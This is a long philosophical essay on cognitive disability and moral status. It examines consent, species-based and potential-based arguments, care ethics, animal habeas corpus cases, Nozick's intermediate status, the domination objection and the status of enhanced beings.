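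Under a single test of competence, if Donna passed, nobody could protect her from harmful sex that she agreed to. If she failed, any sex with her husband was a crime, even if she wanted it. The law in England and Wales is just as strict in one respect, since the Mental Capacity Act forbids anyone to consent to sex on behalf of a person who lacks capacity.

Bromwich and Millum think Donna may well have kept the capacity to value. Her affection for Henry was steady and suited the setting, as she held his hand in public and sought sex only in private. If so, she could give valid consent, and her carers should have asked whether the relationship was good for her. If intimacy made her happy, they should probably have allowed it. If she became inconsolable each time Henry left, he should have declined intimacy, and the staff could have stepped in if he did not. Bromwich and Millum admit that the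 press reports give too little detail to settle what she could still value.

### Objections

Bromwich and Millum argue that the power to consent is worth having even when others can overrule it, because it lets a person permit things as well as refuse them. Without it, Medhi's agreement could not make it lawful for anyone to cut his hair or draw his blood. They add that even though he lacks a claim against paternalism, anyone who stops him must justify doing so, taking into account the value to him of making his own decisions. This is a fair answer, but it leaves people who only just meet the test with much less control than the word "consent" suggests, since Bromwich and Millum accept that others may often overrule them.

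A more troubling objection is that the account might seem to make older children's consent to sex with adults valid, since many of them can value things and understand what sex is. Bromwich and Millum answer that competence is only one condition of valid consent, and that in actual cases adults use manipulation and coercion, so the child's agreement is not voluntary. They also argue that such sex is wrong whether or not the child consents, because the adult exploits and greatly harms the child. The exploitation argument is stronger because it does not require showing how the adult obtained the child's agreement in each case. The objection may be worse for their opponents. If valid consent always gave a person a claim against paternalism, then anyone who intervened would wrong a child who met every condition.

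Neither reply deals with the power that the account gives carers. Donna's nursing home already believed it was acting in her interests when it recommended keeping her and her husband mostly apart. Den Hartogh describes a woman with dementia who feels that others do not respect her wishes or treat her as an equal when they stop her cooking her own meals or spending her own money. No explanation is likely to change her mind. He writes that her carers may be able to justify what they do, but not to her. Someone in Donna's position can rarely hire a lawyer or move to another home, so a standard based on her interests protects her only if someone outside the home can check how the staff apply it.

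## Species, potential and relationships: replies that drop the individual test

Most people think it would be just as wrong to kill or experiment on a woman who cannot make any decisions for herself as to do either to anyone else. If rationality gives ordinary adults their moral status, philosophers who agree have to explain why. Suppose Ada has a radical cognitive disability and scores 1 on the ten-point scale, as does a dog called Rex. A test of individual rationality treats them alike. To give Ada full moral status but not Rex, a philosopher must find something that she has and he lacks, and show that it matters. The main candidates are her species, what she could have become, and her relationships with other people.

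### Membership of a rational kind

In *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research*, the philosopher Carl Cohen (1986) defended animal experiments by arguing that rights depend on the kind of being one is. He held that rights are claims that moral agents can make against one another, so only beings that can grasp rules of duty have them. Critics objected that people who are comatose or have brain damage cannot grasp such rules. Cohen replied that the capacity for moral judgement "is not a test to be administered to human beings one by one". On his view, a comatose person still has rights because humans are the kind of being that can make moral claims. Animals are not, so they have no rights, although Cohen thought that people should still treat them humanely.

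Cohen added, "What humans retain when disabled, animals have never had." This may be true of a man in a coma, but Ada never had the capacity for moral judgement. She only belongs to a species whose members usually have it, and Cohen does not explain why that is enough to give her rights.

Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen's 'Kind' Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, objected that by Cohen's reasoning a student who fails every test should pass the course if the other students are passing. Cohen could answer that a course grade is supposed to measure the individual, while other kinds of standing are not. For example, a baby can be a citizen from birth without knowing what a country is. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why species should be the group that counts, when Ada is also a mammal and most mammals cannot make moral claims.

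McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, found the same argument in Scanlon and in the legal philosopher John Finnis, who wrote that a person belongs to a kind of being with a rational nature. McMahan suspected that people like the argument because it usually raises someone's status, so he imagined a case in which it lowers someone's status. In this case, human beings are born sinful and deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them, but God created one woman without original sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. If God judges her by her kind, she deserves Hell. Most people would expect a just God to consider whether she herself is sinful.

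A defender might reply that humans are supposed to be rational but are not supposed to be sinful, so only rationality belongs to the norm for the species. McMahan considered a similar reply in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, when discussing whether disability is a misfortune. He answered that such a norm is a value judgement, not a fact of biology, so anyone who appeals to it assumes what they set out to prove. The same objection applies to using the norm to establish moral status. The value judgement could still be correct, but its defenders need to argue for it.

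### The superchimp

In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan had earlier attacked species norms with a thought experiment. Genetic engineers give a chimpanzee the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child. Some years later, brain damage reduces this "Superchimp" to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among the others. If we judge how well off it is by the norm for its species, it is no worse off than they are. McMahan thought it was clearly worse off.

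He then supposed that the enhancement is heritable and that the clever chimpanzees come to outnumber the ordinary ones. The ordinary chimpanzees would be far below the norm for their species and so count as unfortunate, although nothing about them had changed.

McMahan was writing about misfortune, but the example is easy to adapt to moral status. If a being's status depends on what is usual for its species, ordinary chimpanzees would gain full moral status once most chimpanzees were clever. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, offered a human version in which gene editing splits humanity into two species, A and B, that can no longer interbreed. By coincidence, every child in the next generation of A-humans has a severe cognitive disability, as do a few B-children. Judged by what is usual for their species, the disabled B-children have a higher status than the A-children,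 who have the same disability.

Defenders of species norms can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cognitive disability explains, that the norm doesn't depend on how many humans can reason. Reasoning would remain part of human nature even if most people lost the ability. This reply deals with both examples, but it makes the norm harder to identify. McMahan points out that our earliest human ancestors may have had minds more like those of living apes than like ours. Since they were human too, it is unclear why present-day adults should set the standard for the whole species.

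Species also cannot be the only thing that matters. If biologists found a chimpanzee that was self-conscious and directed its own life, most people would give it a much higher status than other chimpanzees, perhaps the same as a human person's. Scanlon's version allows for this because he wrote that the beings we can wrong include "at least" those of a kind that can normally respond to reasons, so a being might also qualify through its own abilities.

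### A rational nature that cannot be exercised

The Catholic philosopher Patrick Lee, in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject*, rejects the appeal to typical members. He agrees with McMahan that whatever gives a being rights must belong to that being, but he thinks Ada has it. Lee holds that all human beings have a "radical capacity" for conceptual thought and choice, which comes with their nature even if they cannot use it yet. A student who has never run a marathon can truthfully say she can run one if she trains for eight or ten weeks. Similarly, an embryo can reason if it has time to develop. Lee argues that growing from a radical capacity to a usable one is only a change of degree, which cannot justify giving someone rights they did not have before.

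He supports this with the case of a man in a coma whose disease has destroyed all his memories and skills. The man will wake up but will have to relearn everything, including how to walk and talk. It would be wrong to kill him, and his past consciousness cannot be the reason, because none of it will return. Lee concludes that the reason is the man's rational nature. Another explanation is that killing him would take away the future he would otherwise have. That explanation does not help Ada, who will never be able to reason.

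Lee answers that something is blocking Ada's capacity. He says the same about an infant with anencephaly, who had the genetic instructions for a normal brain from conception and whom surgeons may one day be able to treat. As long as part of the brain remains, he writes, "one cannot exclude the possibility" of recovery. But being unable to exclude recovery does not show that the infant has the capacity. The claim is weaker still for someone whose genes never contained the instructions for the relevant parts of the brain.

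Future medicine might also help Rex. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan imagines inserting genes that make a dog's brain grow new tissue, so that the dog becomes a person over several years. Lee could say that treatment would remove an obstacle in Ada but add something foreign to Rex. McMahan considers a similar distinction, between internal and external potential, and thinks it is only a matter of degree. If Ada's disability is genetic, her treatment might also have to add a good deal.

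Lee's account has a more basic problem. He holds that anything without the radical capacity for reason is not human, which is why he says that a body kept working after total brain death is no longer a human being. So if scientists somehow proved that Ada had never had this capacity, Lee could not say that she has rights because she is human, since he would have to conclude that she is not.

Many readers will also object that the account gives full rights to embryos, although Lee thinks this is correct. The philosopher Matthew Liao reaches nearly the same conclusion for a different reason. He thinks the genetic basis for moral agency, which almost all human embryos have, is enough for full moral status.

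### People who could have been persons

The usual objection to appeals to potential, which the American philosopher Joel Feinberg made famous, is that someone who might acquire a qualification does not yet have the rights that go with it. A medical student might become a surgeon but is not yet allowed to operate. In a 2016 article, the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan looked instead at potential that a being has missed. He suggested that Ada matters more than Rex because she could have been a person, meaning someone self-conscious and at least minimally rational. He used the term "modal person" for someone who could have been a person but now cannot become one. In philosophy, "modal" refers to what is possible or necessary.

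Under Kagan's proposal, Ada's interests count for more than the similar interests of a dog with the same abilities, but not necessarily for as much as a person's. He also suggested that being a modal person comes in degrees, an idea he developed in a later book. On this view, someone whose brain was injured in the womb came very close to being a person, so her status is nearer to a typical human's than to an animal's. Kagan also thought that most of the harm people do to animals is unjustified.

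Kagan compared this with regret, which is often stronger when we only just miss something good. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, replied with an example from American football. Fans feel worse when a kick bounces off the upright than when it misses by a wide margin, but the team gets no points either way. That Ada could have been a person may be a good reason for sadness without being a reason to give her a higher status.

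DeGrazia also compared two infants who lack cerebral hemispheres. One would have developed normally but for an accident in the womb. The other's condition is genetic, and DeGrazia assumes, as many philosophers do, that nobody could have existed with different genes. Only the first infant could have been a person, so only that infant gains a higher status from Kagan's proposal. This difference in status is very hard to accept, since nothing about the infants as they are now would justify treating them differently.

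In his book, Kagan rejects the assumption that an individual could not have had different genes. Both infants could then have been persons, and so could anyone else with a genetic disability. But perhaps Rex could also have had genes for a much better brain. Kagan answers that this would have required such extensive changes that Rex is at most a very weak modal person.

If an individual has moral status because it might have become a person, its status depends on the state of technology. DeGrazia points out that once vets could turn dogs into persons, it would be true that any normal dog might have become one. A dog would then gain moral status because of a laboratory invention, even if nobody ever used it on that dog.

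McMahan doubts that many people with radical cognitive disabilities are modal persons. He holds that each of us is a conscious mind rather than a human organism, and he thinks that in most cases of radical disability the brain loses the basis for personhood before consciousness begins. The mind that later appears never had a chance of becoming a person, although the organism did. This theory of identity is controversial, but McMahan's other objection does not depend on it. A healthy newborn can still become a person, so under Kagan's official definition she is not a modal person. An infant with anencephaly, who can no longer become one, seems to qualify for a status the healthy newborn lacks. If Kagan extends the higher status to everyone with potential, the interests of a late foetus may count for more than those of a severely disabled adult, because the foetus is closer to becoming a person.

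Lloyd thinks that any theory ranking humans above animals must base the ranking either on beings' actual abilities, which lowers Ada's status, or on facts so remote from those abilities that it is hard to see why they matter. He prefers to give all or almost all animals, including humans, the same status, which makes Ada an equal but also makes Rex one. Lloyd acknowledges that many people think it wrong to take one healthy person's organs to save five others, but permissible to do the same with rabbits. Unless they are mistaken, this is a serious objection to his view.

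### The tie of birth

Scanlon also appealed to Ada's relation to the rest of us, writing that the mere fact that a being is "of human born" is a strong reason to give it the same status as other humans. Since Ada cannot judge whether our treatment of her is justified, we should ask what she could reasonably reject if she understood the question. A trustee can object on her behalf, because she has reason to want anything that any human has reason to want, as long as she can benefit from it. Rex has no tie of birth to us, but Scanlon left open whether animals could have trustees too.

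Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers, who write on disability and justice, compared such a trustee to an artificial limb. A trustee who pays close attention to what Ada enjoys and avoids may help her form her own idea of a good life, as an artificial leg helps someone walk. The comparison works best when Ada has preferences for the trustee to build on. If the trustee has to do all the thinking, it is hard to see how the result could be Ada's own view. A devoted owner could also do much of this for Rex.

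McMahan's main objection to the tie of birth is that it gives duties only to those who share it. If intelligent Martians landed, they would have no such tie to Ada. Their only reason to treat her well would be respect for her human relatives, just as a guest should be kind to the family dog out of respect for the family. A status that holds only for those related to her does not seem to be full moral status. Membership of a rational kind avoids this objection, because Martians could recognise it too.

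The Martian example is hypothetical, so a more serious question is whether sharing a species is the right sort of relation to justify favouring someone. McMahan argues that it is purely biological, like belonging to the same race, which few people now think is a good reason to favour anyone. It lacks the personal closeness of being someone's parent and the shared values of belonging to a culture. He adds that favouring our own species helps relatively few disabled people but encourages us to ignore the suffering of a huge number of animals.

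The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to compare favoring humans with racism. People often oppose racism by appealing to the humanity of its victims, and nearly everyone accepts "he's a human being" as a reason for helping a stranger. Williams is right about how people argue, but racists were wrong chiefly because they mistreated people who could suffer and make plans like anyone else. Someone could condemn them for this without thinking that species matters in itself.

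Some philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, including Cora Diamond and Stephen Mulhall, go further than Williams. They think "human being" is a moral idea as well as a biological one. As part of learning what a human being is, children learn that people have names and that we do not eat people, even when they are dead. On this view, Ada is not a marginal case whose status needs a special argument. McMahan calls it "moral alchemy" to turn facts about some individuals into duties towards others, but Diamond and Mulhall would reply that the idea of a human being was never morally neutral.

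Their view describes ordinary moral thinking better than a list of mental abilities does, but it offers less guidance when people disagree about what that thinking requires. People who share the view disagree, for example, about whether embryos are human beings in the relevant sense. Knowing that Carrie Buck was human also did not stop the judges from allowing her sterilisation.

### Kittay and the relationship of care

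Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive and physical disabilities, starts her argument from the work of caring for someone. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she wrote that every person is "some mother's child", using "mother" for whoever does the mothering. A mother cares for her child as someone who matters in their own right. She cannot do this work properly if everyone else is free to treat the child as a thing. So if a society owes respect to caregivers, it must also respect the people they care for.

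Kittay's account gives Ada full status whatever her abilities. It does not give Rex the same status, however much his owner loves him, because she thinks membership of a family and of a species matters in a way that keeping a pet does not. She also rejects the idea that favouring one's own species is like aggressive nationalism.

McMahan accepts that parents have special reasons to care for their children, but he thinks those reasons apply only to the parents. Other people should respect the relationship without having to share the parents' view of the child. Ada's protection would also be insecure if it depended on relatives who love her, since they could die or abandon her. Kittay can reply that an orphan is still some mother's child. This reply makes Ada's status secure, but it bases that status on a fact about human birth, so it faces much the same objections as Scanlon's tie of birth.

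In September 2008, Kittay and the philosopher Licia Carlson brought the two sides together at a Stony Brook University conference on cognitive disability, held in New York City. Singer argued in his talk that people should give up the belief that all human lives have equal value, and proposed a graduated view covering both humans and animals. During a discussion, he pressed Kittay to name a morally important difference between people with profound disabilities and animals with similar abilities. She answered that being human is a way of being in the world and with other people, not a bundle of capacities.

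Kittay rejected Singer's question because he was asking for the sort of capacity that she thinks moral status does not depend on. She was entitled to do so, since they were disputing whether status depends on capacities. But her answer would not persuade anyone who did not already share her view.

Kittay also thought that Singer and McMahan had some of their facts wrong. For example, she has written that some people with severe cognitive disabilities clearly appreciate music. McMahan replies that if no animal can do this, those people may not be radically cognitively limited in his sense, and that someone would still have to show why appreciating music matters to moral status. Almost no discovery about real people could then refute his argument, since each discovery only removes someone from the group. But the argument also applies to fewer real people than readers are likely to assume.

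### Caring, and being reared as a person

Jaworska, whose earlier work based autonomy on the capacity to value, argued in 2007 that the capacity to care is enough for full moral status. Caring involves more than wanting something. A toddler who cares about her brother is pleased when he is happy, upset when he is hurt and worried when he might get hurt, and these feelings form a lasting pattern. She can care without reflecting on her feelings or making plans. Many people who would fail a test of practical reason can care in this way.

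Jaworska's reply keeps the individual test but makes it easier to pass by testing for the capacity to care instead of the capacity to reason. Ada and Rex each have full moral status if they can care. If neither can, the test gives Ada no higher status than Rex. Caring also comes in degrees, so Jaworska still has to explain why those who care more deeply do not have a higher status. For the people it includes, her account is still a large improvement on a test of reasoning.

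In 2014, Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum argued that a baby has a higher status than a dog with similar mental abilities because someone can rear the baby as a person, which changes what the baby's activities are. When a father reads to his small son to teach him to read, and the boy turns the pages and babbles, the boy is already doing an incomplete version of reading. A dog that has learned to turn pages for biscuits is only doing a trick. They think the ability to take part in such incomplete activities has the same kind of value as the mature abilities that give adults their status.

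A child qualifies if she is able to be reared in this way, even if she has no actual parent, so an abandoned baby has the same status as one who is loved. Ada qualifies if she can imitate the activities of persons in some form, even if she will never complete them. But the account does not cover people who are barely conscious and will never be able to imitate such activities, whose status is most in doubt.

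The account also has to explain why nobody can rear Rex as a person. A determined owner could talk to him, give him a place at the table and try to teach him manners. If this does not count as rearing him as a person because he will never become one, then raising Ada does not seem to count either. Jaworska and Tannenbaum answered their critics partly by appealing to what a being needs to flourish. Being reared as a person may be essential to a good life for Ada, while Rex can live very well without it. This is plausible, and it can be checked by seeing how people like Ada respond to such an upbringing. But if the claim is only that humans normally need it, the problem of species norms returns.

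### Whether equality needs an argument

None of these replies gives full moral status to every human being without raising a serious difficulty. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas argued in 2016 that equality does not depend on finding a better one. They borrowed a strategy from the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. Moore was more certain that he had hands than of any premise in the sceptics' arguments. Curtis and Vehmas think we are likewise more certain that all human beings are morally equal, and superior to other animals, than of any argument against it. On their view, Ada has full status and Rex does not, even if nobody can explain why.

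The strategy is reasonable up to a point. When a valid argument leads to the conclusion that scientists may experiment on Ada, it makes sense to suspect the premises. But strong moral convictions have often been wrong, and Singer gives them no special authority. McMahan gives them some weight, but he thinks they must survive criticism, especially when they conflict with other firm beliefs. The two parts of Curtis and Vehmas's claim are also not equally certain. Most of us are very sure that nobody should experiment on Ada. We have less reason to be sure that Rex matters less, because people who benefit from using animals have an obvious motive for believing it.

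Disability scholars have a more basic complaint, which is that philosophers began comparing disabled people with animals mainly to change people's minds about animals or abortion, rather than out of interest in disabled people. Carlson and Kittay, among others, regard many of the comparisons as offensive and unnecessary. Kittay has argued that philosophers who use a group of people to make a point have a duty to learn about them, to admit what they do not know and to consider the effects of what they write. Sunaura Taylor, a disabled writer and animal campaigner, argued in *Beasts of Burden* (2017) that people can defend animals without setting disabled people against them.

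This complaint does not refute the argument from marginal cases, but it is a good reason to present it differently. One infant with anencephaly is enough for the argument, so describing the supposed abilities of people with profound intellectual disabilities adds very little, and a careless description can harm them. Philosophers do need to discuss living people when the question is how to treat them, and then Kittay's rules seem like the least that readers should expect.

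### Chimpanzees and elephants in court

American judges have faced the same comparison. Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organisation, has asked courts to free captive animals through habeas corpus, in which a judge decides whether a detention is lawful. One of its first cases concerned Tommy, a chimpanzee whom Patrick Lavery kept in a cage in New York State. In 2014 an appeal court ruled in *Lavery* that legal rights go with legal duties, and that a chimpanzee cannot bear duties or be held legally responsible for its actions.

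In a footnote, the court acknowledged that some people are less able to bear duties than others, but said that human beings collectively have this ability. It added that nothing in its decision limited anyone's rights. Its reasoning is very close to Cohen's and has the same gap, because the court did not explain why a group's abilities should give rights to a member who lacks them. In 2018 Eugene Fahey, a judge on New York's highest court, noted that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, yet nobody thinks that this prevents a parent from seeking habeas corpus for a child.

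In *Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court ruled five to two that habeas corpus did not apply to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had once recognised herself in a mirror. The majority repeated that animals cannot bear legal duties, either individually or collectively. But it also said that intelligence and autonomy do not determine who can use habeas corpus, which protects humans because they are human. Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, replied that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, whom the law treated as property.

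The majority's reasoning protects Ada better than *Lavery* does, because it does not make her rights depend on what she or anyone else can do. But it gives a sceptic no reason to think that being human matters.

Colorado's supreme court reached the same result about five zoo elephants in January 2025. In July 2026 Michigan's supreme court declined to hear an appeal on behalf of chimpanzees at an Upper Peninsula zoo (Pluta 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). Justice Elizabeth Welch would have heard the appeal in light of the scientific evidence about chimpanzees' thoughts and feelings (Coleman 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*).

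In October 2026, a Pennsylvania appeal court ruled on five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh zoo. "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ," wrote Judge Kunselman (2026) in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, using a traditional name for habeas corpus. The court adopted the trial judge's opinion, which relied on the meaning of "person". Pennsylvania's habeas corpus law covers any person but does not define the term, so the trial judge consulted another statute and two dictionaries and concluded that an elephant is not one.

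The other statute's definition of "person" includes corporations, partnerships and trusts, none of which can think or feel. Legislators can therefore make something a legal person for a given purpose without deciding that it is rational or even has a mind. They could do the same for elephants. The Pennsylvania ruling shows what the law currently means, but it does not settle whether the law is fair to elephants. The ruling is also non-precedential, so it does not bind later courts.

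Hawaiʻi's highest court may yet decide differently. In June 2026 it agreed to hear a case about Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants captured in the wild. They have lived for decades in a 1.5-acre enclosure at the Honolulu Zoo (McKay, 2026, *Hawaii's Highest Court Agrees To Hear Elephants' Bid for Freedom*). The court was still considering the case in November (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*).

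## A status between persons and animals, and the fear of domination

The judges in these cases had to treat an elephant as either a person or property, though many people think it is neither. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick raised a third possibility by asking readers who think it wrong to sacrifice one person for another whether anything could be "morally intermediate between persons and stones". He suggested that if we imagine removing or weakening some of a person's features, we should expect to arrive at such a being, one that is not a mere object but has less protection than a person.

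The same reasoning seems to apply to a human being who has only some of a typical adult's rational capacities. The domination objection is that those with higher status would then be entitled to rule or use such a person.

### Nozick's formula

Nozick thought animals are plausibly the beings in the middle. He imagined that snapping your fingers to music would somehow kill 10,000 contented cows that nobody owned. Anyone who thinks their deaths are a reason not to snap accepts that cows count for something.

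Robert Nozick labelled one view of how much animals count "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, nobody may sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others, except perhaps under extremely strict conditions, but people may sacrifice an animal if others gain more than the animal loses. A farmer could therefore kill one cow to save five from a disease, but could not kill one farmhand to save five others.

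Nozick called this position "too minimal". He thought it made animals too subordinate, because people could go on sacrificing them almost without limit as long as they gained more from each death than the animal lost. He also asked whether it would be all right to genetically engineer natural slaves who were contented with their lot. Someone who cares only about how a being feels has no obvious reason to object. Nozick concluded that utilitarianism is incomplete even for animals.

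Read literally, the formula also requires people to maximise the happiness of all living beings. *'Utilitarianism for animals: deontology for people' and the doing/allowing distinction* (2021) rejects this version, arguing that taking persons seriously as agents means sometimes letting them do less good than they could. Nozick had mostly avoided this problem by saying he meant only to rule out sacrifices whose losses outweigh their gains.

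A harder question is who counts as "people". The formula protects all human beings, but Nozick's argument for a middle status starts by removing some of a person's features. Ada, who has a radical cognitive disability, lacks those features, so the argument implies that she has the middle status even though the formula gives her the highest. In a footnote, Nozick asked whether an individual far below the norm for its species should still have the status of its species, and whether it would be odd to treat two beings with identical abilities differently, but he set the problem aside.

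### Who may be sacrificed for whom

Nozick also imagined all organisms on an ascending scale, with three levels of protection.

| Status | For whose sake may others sacrifice this being? |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's |
| 2 | Only beings higher on the scale |
| 3 | Beings at the same level or higher |

If humans have status 1 and animals have status 3, nothing seems to have status 2. Nozick suggested that humans might be the ones who have it. In that case, the rule against using one person for another's benefit would hold only among people, and a higher being could permissibly use them for its own benefit.

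He pointed out that as long as people never meet anything above them, they would reach the same verdict about every actual case whether they gave humans status 1 or status 2. Our moral experience so far is therefore poor evidence that we have status 1.

### McMahan's intermediate status

McMahan proposed a middle status to defend a threshold. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he explored the idea that killing any person is equally wrong, whether the victim is old or young, clever or slow. He used "person" to mean an individual above a certain level of self-consciousness and minimal rationality. In *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008), he explained that he had assumed this equality for the sake of argument, without endorsing or challenging it. Below the threshold, the wrongness of killing depends on how much the victim would lose by dying and how closely its present mind is connected with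 the future it would lose.

Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, objects that any such line is arbitrary and ties a huge difference in status to a trivial difference in mind. McMahan answered this charge by introducing an intermediate status, so that a being near the threshold need not be either a full person or something much less, but Ebert argues that this does not solve the problem.

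A middle status might shrink the jump in protection at the threshold without removing it, as some invented figures show. Suppose protection is worth 20 just below the line and 100 just above it, a jump of 80. A middle status worth 60 replaces this with two jumps of 40, and someone at either boundary still gains or loses 40 because of a trivial mental difference. Nine evenly spaced middle levels would leave ten jumps of 8. Only a fully graded status removes the jumps, but it also ends equality among persons.

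The middle status still helps someone just below the original line, who now loses 40 instead of 80. It also halves the damage when an examiner puts someone on the wrong side of a boundary, although examiners can now make that mistake at two boundaries.

In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan asks whether rank also affects how much suffering matters. Some philosophers think the reason not to make an innocent individual suffer is equally strong whoever the individual is. McMahan finds it plausible that this reason is weaker for beings with very low psychological capacities. He considers whether most animals rank between those beings and persons, so that their suffering has intermediate importance.

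If the same rule applied to Ada, burning her would be less wrong than giving a typical adult an equally painful burn. This is much harder to accept than the claim that she would lose less by dying. Someone who makes plans may lose them in death, but Ada's inability to plan does not make a burn hurt her less.

### The domination objection in steps

The argument against a middle status runs as follows:

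1. Those in the middle have a lower status than persons because they have less rational capacity.
2. A lower status means weaker protection, so some benefits to others that would not justify harming a person do justify harming someone in the middle.
3. Persons are among the others who can benefit.
4. Persons may therefore sometimes harm those in the middle for their own benefit, although they may not treat one another in this way.
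5. Those in the middle have no similar permission to harm persons.
6. A middle status therefore gives the more rational a one-sided title to use the less rational.

In practice, persons will also decide who belongs in the middle and which benefits are large enough to justify using them, so they will have a stake in the outcome. The defenders of natural slavery and the sterilisation laws had the same conflict of interest. But the argument does not depend on bias or cruelty. Even if a perfect test placed someone in the middle and an honest committee weighed the benefits, persons would still be entitled to use that individual.

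The second step is the questionable one. A lower status might mean weaker protection against harm, or it might mean, for example, a weaker claim to be rescued. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on what a higher rank entitles someone to do.

### Ruling, using and being saved first

The authority to rule others for their own good depends on whether they can manage the decision themselves, as Wikler argued, and not on rank. Parents, for example, have this authority over their children, who have equal moral status.

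If Ben has a status between persons and animals and Cleo is a full person, it does not follow that Cleo may run Ben's life. Nor would giving Ben full status help him understand a complicated lease. The objection therefore fails as an argument about authority. But if Ben's guardian thinks his interests count for less than her own, she may start to sacrifice them to her own convenience while claiming to guide him.

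The objection is much stronger against using others. Sencerz (2023), in *Toward a Moderate Hierarchical View About the Moral Status of Animals*, defends a principle the philosopher Donald VanDeVeer proposed in 1979 for conflicts between species. VanDeVeer distinguished three kinds of interest. Basic interests include food and freedom from intense pain. Serious interests, such as a lonely child's interest in a pet, are in things a being can survive without, but only with difficulty. Peripheral interests are all those less important, such as a dog's interest in toys.

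Under his principle, people may not kill a wildebeest to make a fly-swatter from its tail, because this would sacrifice a basic interest for a peripheral one. But they may sacrifice a basic interest of one being for a similar interest of another that has significantly greater mental capacities. If the gap in capacities is substantial, they may even sacrifice a basic interest for one that is serious but not basic.

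VanDeVeer limited the principle to conflicts between species. But if mental capacity explains why an animal's life may be sacrificed for a human's serious interest, he needs a further reason why Ada's life may not be sacrificed for Cleo's. There is none on an individual test, since Ada and the dog Rex both score 1, so the domination objection succeeds against a middle status of this kind.

A higher rank might instead mean being saved first when not everyone can survive. In Sencerz's example, three men and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only three, and all will die unless one goes overboard. Sencerz thinks the men should stay because their mental capacities are much greater, and he doubts that Regan's theory of equal inherent value can explain this. But Regan agreed that the dog should go, because death would be a smaller loss to the dog than to any of the men.

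One person can therefore have priority over another without having a higher rank. McMahan describes a runaway train that will kill hundreds of people unless someone diverts it onto one of two side tracks. A 20-year-old is stuck on one and a 90-year-old on the other. Some people who believe in human equality would toss a coin. Others would send the train towards the 90-year-old, who has less to lose, and they can do so without thinking that the older person has a lower moral status.

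Being saved first is also different from being entitled to use someone. The men in the lifeboat gain nothing from the dog's presence, since they would have been safe if it had not been aboard. If they were starving and killed it for food, they would profit from its presence. Domination means profiting from others in this way, so priority in rescue does not by itself amount to domination.

Giving priority to people who reason better can still be very unjust. Suppose that whenever two patients needed a hospital's only ventilator, the hospital gave it to the one who reasoned better. People with intellectual disabilities would die in emergencies that others survived, although nobody had ruled or used them. The domination objection does not cover this wrong, so a middle status could avoid domination and still be unacceptable.

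### Beings above persons

If having more reason entitles persons to use beings with less, it might also entitle a being with still more reason to use persons. Nozick imagined visitors from another planet who pass through all our stages of moral development in childhood and then, they say, through fourteen more. They claim they may sacrifice us for their well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities. They cannot explain why, because we are too primitive to follow the reasoning.

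Nozick did not say whether we should believe them. He pointed out that a later stage of development can be a decline, since people also have to pass through earlier stages to reach senility. He also doubted that being very clever, or having an IQ above some threshold, is in itself a reason for special protection. If it were, he asked, would beings more intelligent than us be entitled to treat us without limits?

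Nozick later suggested, in a book review quoted in *The Ethics of Killing*, that the members of any species may give one another extra weight. On this view, people with the most severe cognitive disabilities might be owed special respect only by other humans. This would protect Ada from us, but it would also let the visitors favour one another over all of us.

More recent philosophers have asked the question about humans radically enhanced by biotechnology. In 2009 the American philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that personhood is a threshold with no status above it. Terrill (2022) explains in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* that for Buchanan, any being that meets the conditions for personhood has the same moral status, however much better others can think. Such theories base status on the capacity to reason about what to do and to hold others accountable. An ordinary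 woman who can ask an enhanced neighbour to justify breaking a promise has this capacity, even if the neighbour has far more of it.

Buchanan also found it hard to imagine how an enhancement could create a higher status. Terrill replies that being unable to imagine something does not make it impossible. DeGrazia (2012) had tried to describe beings with such a status. They would be impartial when they should be, judge correctly under stress, rarely act against their better judgement and work out the consequences of their choices. Their capacities might exceed ours by as much as ours exceed those of animals that can merely feel.

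Thomas Douglas argued in 2013 that radically enhanced beings might do entirely new things, not just do the old things better. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a higher status would require a difference in kind. He also described moral status as a positional good, meaning that its value to those who have it depends on the status of others.

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, argued by induction that a moral status higher than that of persons is possible. Many people already recognise three levels: rocks have no moral status, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more. Agar thought it reasonable to expect further levels. But three levels are too few to establish a pattern, especially since they seem to mark different things. Others can hurt a being that can feel, and they can owe a justification to one that can reason. Agar needs to say what new kind of claim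 a superior being could have.

Agar's account of what would follow is more persuasive. He distinguished a supreme emergency, in which people may sacrifice even individuals of the highest status to save many more of their equals, from a supreme opportunity, in which they may sacrifice beings of lower status to gain something very valuable. Many people already think medical research on animals is such an opportunity. If superior beings had a higher status than ours, they could sacrifice us in the same way. Agar concluded that it would be wrong to create them.

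Michael Hauskeller, replying to Agar in the same year, wrote of situations in which "we cannot protect all" and have to sacrifice some to save others. Such situations require a rule about whom to save first. Someone could accept that superior beings should come first in a disaster and still deny that they may kill people to cure their own illnesses. Agar's argument about supreme opportunities requires the stronger claim that beings of higher rank may use those of lower rank. If we reject that claim when we are the ones at risk, we also have to reconsider it for animals and anyone else we place below us.

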